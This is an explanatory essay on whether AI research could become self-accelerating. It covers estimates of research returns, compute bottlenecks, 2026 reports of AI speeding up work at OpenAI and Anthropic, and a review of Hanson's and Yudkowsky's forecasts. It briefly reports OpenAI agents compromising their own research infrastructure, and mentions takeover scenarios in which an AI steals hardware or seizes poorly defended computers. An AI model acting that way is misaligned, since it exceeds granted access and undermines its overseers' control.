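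If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7 percent. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.15), a fall of about 10 percent. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

The two cases look similar for quite a while. If the first doubling takes a month, the AI with r = 1.2 becomes a thousand times more efficient in 7.5 months, and the one with r = 0.8 does so in just under 17 months. So an r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but progress could still be very fast for a year or two. The value of r alone also doesn't determine how strongly growth speeds up. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the growth rate rises by 12 percent per doubling instead of 7 percent.

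Moore's law shows that r can be high even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled slightly more than four times, so r was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates, based on research spending, of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about engineers who run on their own chips corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so a is 2. He overlooked the growing number of researchers. Correcting for this by raising β to 0.2, which matches an r of 5, lowers a only to 1.8, and the engineers' progress still explodes.

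For the whole economy, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32, with λ set to 1. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research effort as the last. A research workforce that only doubled whenever productivity doubled would fall far short of that, so better ideas alone would not sustain accelerating growth.

### Estimates for software

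For AI, the important value is the one for software, because a company can improve its software without waiting for new chips. Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 2.4 for r. But this shortcut works well only when both quantities grow steadily, and the number of tests didn't. A statistical model that used the whole history gave an estimate of 0.83, about a third as much.

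For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues knew little more than the average rate of improvement. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on each subject, and combined these figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. The last column of the table shows how much research effort must grow with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady.

| Field | r | 90% range | Growth in effort needed |
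|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.3-fold |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.9-fold |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.6-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.5-fold |
| Satisfiability | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.2-fold |

Every figure in the last column is above 1, so ideas became harder to find in all five fields. On a fixed set of chips, the number of AI researchers would double each time efficiency doubled. If the central estimates are right, that would be enough in every field except chess. But only satisfiability has a range entirely above 1, and the evidence for its estimate is weak. The estimate combines a remark that software had contributed at least as much as hardware with an assumption that hardware doubled in power every two years.

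These fields are also rather unlike building a language model. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, assumes 1.25 is typical of software and allows for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, looked at language models more directly. They judged that efficiency was doubling about every six months. They also judged that counting new abilities might raise r by up to a factor of two, as might counting improvements made after the main training. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4.

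They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and could pick easy improvements that worked only at the new scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips can't do that. The earlier finding that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power makes this adjustment seem sensible, but its size is a guess.

Eth and Davidson also pointed out that full automation would speed up research at the start, whatever the value of r. The chips used to train a model can run a huge number of copies, so the research workforce might suddenly grow to the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Eth and Davidson guessed that software would then double in efficiency every month or two. Even at r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month and extra researchers never duplicate work, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing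 down. Progress that fast would support part of Yudkowsky's forecast even without an explosion.

### Two estimates from 2026

All these calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, so they imply that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky had made the same point by comparing chimpanzees with scientists.

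Tadepalli therefore estimates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research increases the amount of work AI can do on tasks it has already mastered. Capability returns measure how quickly research removes the limit set by tasks that only people can do. Both must be above 1 for an explosion on a fixed number of chips. If only efficiency improves fast enough, people become the bottleneck, and if only capability does, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

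The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) divided by the growth rate of staff numbers at leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold a year). The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and is based on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. Both ranges include 1.

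In 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a plausible range, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. One measure, based on the falling price of running models, implies an r of about 1.4. Another, which leaves out every gain that depends on using more computing power, implies about 0.1. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

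Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also arrive at an r of about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. But they ask whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be, though they think it is getting stronger.

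Both groups used the shortcut that overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish. It could overstate r by less for language models, or understate it, but the method is so crude that the difference between 1.07 and 1 means very little.

If r is close to 1, returns are near the balance that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. With r = 1.07 and λ = 0.6, the growth rate would rise by only about 3 percent each time efficiency doubled. The growth rate would double only after about 25 doublings of efficiency, a gain of more than thirty million-fold. That fits gradual acceleration much better than an abrupt takeoff, unless automation brings a large jump in research effort at the start.

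### Can thinking replace experiments?

AIs that do research need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. With a fixed supply of chips, adding more of these researchers doesn't add computing power for experiments. The former Intel employee who answered Yudkowsky in 2008 had described a similar problem with physical tests of transistors.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced research effort in the idea production function with a combination of two inputs, thinking and the computing power used for research. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

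| σ | What extra thinking can do | When growth keeps speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Make up for a lack of computing power | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Partly make up for it | r times the weight of thinking is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Help only up to a limit | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

If σ is 1 and thinking and computing power matter equally, an explosion requires r to be above 2. If σ is below 1, even a very high r is not enough. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit each of thinking and computing power, weighted equally. Unlimited extra thinking can then at most double its research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, so on their account a σ below 1 probably prevents an explosion.

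The estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests σ is high. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

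Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power. They assumed that a useful experiment has to be as large as the best current models, or a fixed fraction of that size. The models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The firms still shifted their spending towards computing power, so apparently they can't easily replace experiments with thinking. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

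The two results differ because they measure the scarce input differently. The first is more relevant if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments of a constant size, and the second is more relevant if experiments must grow with the models.

The data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments each firm could run never changed, and they admit that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether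 it did.

The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

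Forethought gives several reasons why computing power might be less of a bottleneck. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting and stop each run as soon as the answer was clear. They might also learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

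The first of these replies doesn't work if experiments have to grow with the best models. Better algorithms then improve the experiments and the models equally, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Using models a thousandth of the size would multiply the number of experiments by a thousand, but only once, so the bottleneck would remain. To escape it, AIs would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

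Training time could also slow progress, since each new model can take months to train. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve it.

A burst of progress can also end because AI speeds up only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues imagine software with two necessary parts that each use computing power. If both use the same amount and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, the software becomes only about twice as efficient. Growth then stalls until AI can improve the other part.

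The size of σ also affects the dispute over locality. If thinking can replace experiments, a company could accelerate on the chips it already owns, without help from the rest of the economy, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. If it can't, the company depends on chip makers who also supply its rivals, which is closer to Hanson's view. Even then, a company that already owned most of the world's chips could pull ahead.

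### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion have too little support. One of his five reasons is that research has diminishing returns.

Thorstad criticises Bostrom's claim that AI might become easier to improve as it gets smarter. Bostrom had supposed that progress in hardware and software doubled the intelligence of AI systems every 18 months. If people's efforts stayed constant, recalcitrance (the difficulty of further improvement) must then have halved with each doubling. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power over the past fifty years. He concludes that recalcitrance has probably been rising.

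Another problem with Bostrom's calculation is that research effort didn't stay constant. If λ is 1, each doubling of a technology multiplies recalcitrance by 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 5, the rough value for chips, recalcitrance falls by 43 percent per doubling, close to the 50 percent Bostrom assumed. At r = 1 it stays the same, and below that it rises. So recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense can fall even when ideas are getting harder to find in the sense Bloom and colleagues meant.

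Thorstad could answer that more efficient chips or software aren't the same as more intelligence. Chess ratings, for example, rise slowly as computing power grows. The calculations with r largely avoid this problem because they require only that the number of AI researchers grows, even if none of them gets smarter. But such growth is closer to Hanson's em economy than to Good's ever smarter machines, and Yudkowsky considered it the least valuable kind.

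One reader objected that growth can accelerate without limit even when returns diminish strongly, and that Thorstad had confused a sudden takeoff with a slower one that also keeps accelerating. Another replied that Thorstad never claimed diminishing returns rule out an explosion, since assuming faster growth elsewhere can offset them. On this reading, he is asking people who make such assumptions to justify them.

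That is a fair demand, and estimates of r are one way to meet it. So far they make an explosion plausible but fall well short of showing that it is likely, because most of their ranges include values both above and below 1. Thorstad's doubts are less of a problem for Hanson, because an em economy can keep growing by building more computers even if r is below 1.

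## What has happened as AI has begun to do AI research?

The estimates of r apply to a laboratory where AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, but an intelligence explosion might start before one does. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked how little ability an AI would need to start an explosion. His upper bound was a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as able as John von Neumann that runs at high speed and in many copies. If that weren't enough, we would be in the fizzle scenario, where a million von Neumanns achieve little more than one.

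The lower bound is harder to guess. The AI needs only the skills that go into improving AI, so it could be bad at most other things. But if it lacks even one of those skills, people have to supply it, and the cycle of improvement runs at human speed. Today's models are already fast and run in parallel, but their abilities are too uneven for a simple answer about whether they are von Neumanns.

An early example of such a loop was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It used Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tested the results automatically and built on the best ones. It made one operation used in Gemini's own training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

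There are three quantities to distinguish here. The first is the share of the work that AI does, which here was the search for a better version of one operation. The second is the speedup of the whole process, which was 1 percent. The third is the return on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement that 1 percent leads to. The figures imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 percent, and the AI had to find improvements elsewhere for the loop to continue.

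### How much of the work does AI do?

OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, the company reported that it had done so. It used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work.

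OpenAI published success rates in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Working without help, its agents completed about 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

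This doesn't mean that AI does 46 percent of the research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate progress if they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at. People also still made the most important decisions. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

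Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data undermine forecasts of a rapid takeoff. A projection from benchmark scores suggests that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI's agents managed on real work, which implies tasks of about 12 minutes. Real tasks are messier than benchmarks, and some may have been impossible. The 12-minute figure also probably understates how useful the agents are, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of effort if its mistakes are easy to spot.

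Even so, automating much of the work may speed up research only moderately. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

### Can AI choose the experiments?

One of those tasks is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on this with eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. Each model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two working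 on each problem under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with less than half as much computing time. Its efficiency was 2.3 times theirs, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the quality of their final results doubled steadily, about every 14.6 months, throughout. The two trends are compatible because progress on a problem slows as the easy gains run out. A model that ends up only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. How fast the models seem to improve therefore depends on the unit used to measure them, as it does with chess ratings.

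Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. The models followed, combined or modified published methods, and none invented a new component. The human experts didn't either, so this may reflect the kind of problem rather than a weakness of AI. A clearer weakness was that one of the strongest models rarely repeated experiments to check whether small gains were luck, whereas the best experts did.

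The problems were also easier than most real research because the models could see how well each attempt had scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Making one model think longer between experiments cost 53 percent more and made it about 1.4 times as efficient, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain. This is weak evidence that thinking can replace some experiments.

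### How much faster is research?

The best evidence on overall speed comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A small team from METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

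METR based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

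METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace really had doubled, it would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI was multiplying its pace by about 1.7. If the true speed-up was 1.4, AI was multiplying its pace by about 1.3. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

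Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private measures.

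A speed-up can also have causes unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies started training models to reason at length. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. A new training method might double the pace once without making further doublings more likely.

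### Why the return is hard to measure

The same is true of help from AI. If AI makes research twice as fast but never becomes more helpful than that, progress won't keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Nobody has observed AI research under those conditions, because all of the inputs are growing at once. Cunningham and colleagues collected these estimates:

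| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2- to 3-fold a year |
| Total stock of AI chips | about 3.3-fold a year |
| Computing power used to train a model | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models | 100-fold in six months |

Suppose two laboratories double their pace of research. The first keeps the same staff and chips, but better AI makes them twice as productive. The second gets no help from AI but quadruples its staff and chips, which doubles its pace if λ is 0.5. Their progress would look identical, but only the first gets a return from reinvesting AI in AI research.

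METR was confident that computing power for training hadn't grown fast enough to explain Anthropic's acceleration. This makes it more likely that AI was responsible, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would progress if its computing power stopped growing. Even before the acceleration, the company's pace depended on the chips and staff it was adding.

It is also hard to separate the effects of better AI from those of using more of it. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using just over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The November report put the figure at $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year. Another fourfold increase would make it $2.4 million per researcher, so growth at this rate can't continue for long unless AI becomes much cheaper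 to run.

Some of the growth in inputs results from better AI. A company with a more capable model can sell more of it or raise more money from investors, then use the money to buy more chips. This is a return on reinvestment, but it is slower because it depends on customers, investors and chip makers. It could support the sort of growth Hanson expected, but not a foom lasting weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback from better AI to faster research too weak to sustain itself, but their calculation didn't include improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore added their own results to it. In a laboratory with no human researchers, the feedback would then sustain itself over most of the plausible range for one uncertain quantity, the value of a more capable AI compared with more copies of the same one. If a third of research spending still went to people,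 the feedback would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

These calculations make the big assumption that skill at choosing experiments improves as quickly in large-scale research as it did on one chip. But they illustrate how much the remaining human work could matter. Even if AI speeds up research only modestly today, the feedback loop could be much stronger after full automation.

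### A loop with people in it

In 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, but thought the mediocre stage might last only a month or even an hour. If AlphaEvolve counts as mediocre, that stage has already lasted about a year and a half, long enough for people to measure the acceleration, publish the results and argue about them. In that time AI has gone from saving 1 percent of a model's training time to perhaps doubling one company's rate of progress.

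People have had time to interfere. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for that kind of training on them fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. The company could slow a particular project, but doing so did little to reduce the total amount of such training.

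This is evidence against a very short middle stage, but only indirect evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that almost nothing lies between a stall and an explosion. He was describing an AI that redesigns itself, whereas people still choose the goals and make the main decisions in these laboratories. His reactor example shows why this difference matters, because the chain reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly only while it depended on delayed neutrons.

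Human decisions, months-long training runs and deliveries of new chips slow AI research in a similar way. If AI took over the decisions and found ways to shorten the training, the same returns could produce much faster growth. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So the middle stage has lasted long enough for people to notice and respond to it, but it may not be stable.

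Hanson's expectation of gradual progress fits this period well, but the evidence is mixed on his expectation that the gains would be shared. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large gains from AI research agents, and rivals remain only months behind the best public models. But METR's figure was higher for Anthropic alone than for all companies together. If this isn't a quirk of the benchmarks, Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. Anthropic also said it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently considers some of its advantage easy to copy and worth hiding.

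The gains may also stay within AI research for a while. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad ones that raise economic output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Hanson had expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, but so far the clearest acceleration is at the companies that build it.

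## Which side's forecasts about AI have held up?

In the foom debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also made claims about how AI would develop before any foom, and events have since tested many of them. Some of these claims are relevant to how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are or who keeps the gains, but others have little to do with either question.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, tried to judge whose forecasts had held up better. To avoid picking out lucky hits, the reviewer used only the e-book, and mostly forecasts that appear in it more than once. For each one, the reviewer asked whether events would have surprised a believer in Hanson's view more than a believer in Yudkowsky's.

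| Forecast | Who did better, according to the review | Connection to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a promising approach (Hanson) | Yudkowsky, clearly | Little |
| Ems are slightly likelier to come before other AI (Hanson) | Yudkowsky, slightly | Little |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they learn (Yudkowsky) | Hanson, clearly | Who keeps the gains |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much (Yudkowsky) | Hanson, clearly | Who keeps the gains |
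| Algorithms matter much more than computing power (Yudkowsky) | Hanson, clearly | Size and speed of returns |
| Human knowledge matters less than the right design (Yudkowsky) | Too unclear to call | Size of returns, and who keeps the gains |
| A few insights separate AI from the human level (Yudkowsky) | Hanson, but hard to call | Size of returns |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought a reasonable person could see anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. His lead depends partly on how the forecasts are divided. Two of his three clear wins are about sharing between AI projects, and counting them as one would leave the two men tied on the clearer items. Commenters scored several items the other way, often because they disagreed about what the forecast had meant.

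### Cyc and ems

Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. In 2008 he called the size and scope of its knowledge "truly spectacular". He allowed that other designs might work better, but he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI with random labels to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc, he thought, might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but its other facts would be meaningless.

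Today's leading models can do far more than Cyc without using its 25 million hand-written axioms. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. One commenter on the review still sided with Hanson, arguing that hand-written logic was the only real path to general AI and that language models were toys that couldn't reason or set goals. That argument is hard to maintain now that such models complete research tasks lasting several hours without help.

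Lenat may still have been right that AI needed far more knowledge. Language models have it, but they got it by training on text, so nobody had to enter it by hand.

Hanson also thought ems were slightly more likely than not to arrive before other human-level AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. AI has advanced enormously since then, but in 2023 the reviewer thought ems were as distant as they had been in 2008. The reviewer counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, since both men had been very unsure about dates. The mistake also doesn't undermine Hanson's economic argument, which doesn't depend on ems in particular.

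### How much computing power?

Yudkowsky's most clearly wrong forecast was about hardware. He guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996. He thought a mind designed by a superintelligence could run on something substantially smaller. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, notes that the typical foom scenario of that period involved a small team and very little computing power.

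Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in 2011 he argued that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources.

The review's main evidence for Hanson begins with AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network from 2012. Its main techniques already existed, but its creators ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold in total. According to a comment on the review, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match AlexNet only 44-fold over those years. By these figures, hardware accounts for about three-quarters of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

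Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. The same commenter guesses that the price of computing fell by less than 44-fold. If so, spending on a training run must have risen more than a thousandfold, which a team in a basement couldn't have afforded. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity is still growing, doubling every seven months.

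Some commenters thought the reviewer was underrating algorithms. One guessed that researchers given modern chips in 2008 would still have needed many years to build something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The commenter thought they could have had a small language model working within a year if they had been given the recipe for it instead. The reviewer replied by asking for an example of anything important that had worked without a lot of computing power. These views are compatible, since progress may have needed both algorithms and computing power.

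Another commenter pointed out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and that people can run language models on a laptop. Perhaps, then, thinking takes little computing power and only finding the right program takes a lot. The reviewer answered that the models that fit on a laptop were much less capable than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on much older hardware.

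In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that AI uses so much computing power because of its researchers' mental limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He could be right that a much better designer would need only an old desktop. But people had to build AI first, so this doesn't vindicate his expectation that AI would be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware".

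This item in the review matters most for the speed of a takeoff. An AI that needs a thousand times as much hardware to become much smarter has to buy it, steal it or wait for someone to make it, which makes each round of improvement slower and easier to notice. But hardware also becomes more valuable to an AI that can get it quickly, like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario that takes over poorly defended computers. The success of large models also weakens his argument that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains explains little of the difference in ability.

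One reader thought Yudkowsky had mostly done better in the debate but considered his dismissal of "dumb, scaled" neural networks a major mistake. The reader thought the rest of Yudkowsky's case could be repaired and didn't know how to defend Hanson's.

### Learning from people

Hanson also expected AI to depend heavily on what people had already worked out. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that humans had beaten species with millions of years' more experience because they had better mental architecture. Hanson then imagined a group of humans with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest. He thought ordinary people would still outcompete them because the group would lack civilisation's accumulated knowledge.

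Both men can point to successes. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did. StarCraft is more like real life than Go because players can't see everything their opponents do. Language models depend even more heavily on human content, because developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the work on data, more than for the model's architecture.

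The reviewer declined to name a winner because it was unclear in 2023 whether future AI would look more like AlphaGo Zero or a language model. One commenter would have given the point to Hanson, since the most useful systems relied so much on imitating human experts. Another argued that AI would have to learn from something other than imitation to become strongly superhuman, since even a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would be no smarter than a chimpanzee.

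Developers have since combined the two approaches, first training a model on human text and then having it practise on problems through reinforcement learning. So Hanson was right that human knowledge would be important, but the need for it slowed AI less than one might have expected, because a model can absorb it in months. Public text is also available to every company, which helps rivals keep up. But a model can learn from the existing text only once, so that text can't provide returns that keep growing.

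### Could AIs share what they learn?

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could easily trade knowledge. The systems he saw at AI conferences were designed so differently that getting two of them to exchange facts would have taken an immense amount of work. He expected difficulties even between AIs of the same design. If two of them each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on their own concept of it, their thoughts would effectively be "written in a different language". Yudkowsky also added to Hanson's list of factors that help a winner pull ahead, and his additions in Hanson and Yudkowsky included how much the competitors' designs differ.

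Hanson thought the variety was temporary. He wrote that almost every new technology starts out in a very wide range of styles, including some that are later abandoned, such as steam-powered cars, and then converges on what later seems the obvious design. He expected companies to match standards and share software much more than visionary researchers did.

AI designs did converge, mostly on the transformer. Developers often reuse part of one network in another, and researchers have connected an image network to a language model by training only a simple link between them. They can also merge some models by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. The reviewer therefore called Hanson the clear winner.

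Two commenters thought this point should have gone to Yudkowsky. They argued that companies mostly train new models from scratch, and that two separately trained language models can't simply pool what they know. Averaging their weights works only if the models started from the same weights and went through the same early training. Other commenters replied that a model can still learn from another's outputs, as in distillation.

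The disagreement is partly about what counts as sharing. Yudkowsky's apple argument still applies to separately trained models, whose internal concepts don't match up automatically. But the dispute over locality depends only on whether rivals get the knowledge quickly. Hanson's forecast has held up well on that question, because rivals can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs.

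A similar argument concerned whether an improvement to one AI project would help others. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky was plainly wrong, since a better transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had meant changes an AI makes to its own way of thinking. In a neural network those are changes to the weights, and they are almost useless to another network. But the best-known improvements AI has made to AI so far are the kind the reviewer had in mind. AlphaEvolve's faster operation, for instance, is code that other companies could use on similar chips if they had it.

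The reviewer also drew a lesson about method. Hanson had predicted convergence and sharing from economic ideas that people had already tested elsewhere, whereas Yudkowsky had based his views about computing power partly on human evolution. This is some, fairly weak support for Hanson's rule that people should test an abstraction on familiar things first, because there were only a few forecasts and Hanson was wrong about Cyc and ems.

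### One general system

Yudkowsky believes language models supported his view of generality more strongly than he had expected. He told Ngo that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between himself and Hanson. He said GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had argued for and could handle a wider range of subjects. He recalled pointing out in the debate that people can design cars although they have no "Car Design Cortex".

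The reviewer searched the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. But Yudkowsky had made a related argument, doubting that an AI could match humans at something like biology research without "a whole mind and architecture standing behind it" that could learn many other jobs. This is a forecast that such an AI would have broad abilities, but it doesn't cover whether the design would be simple.

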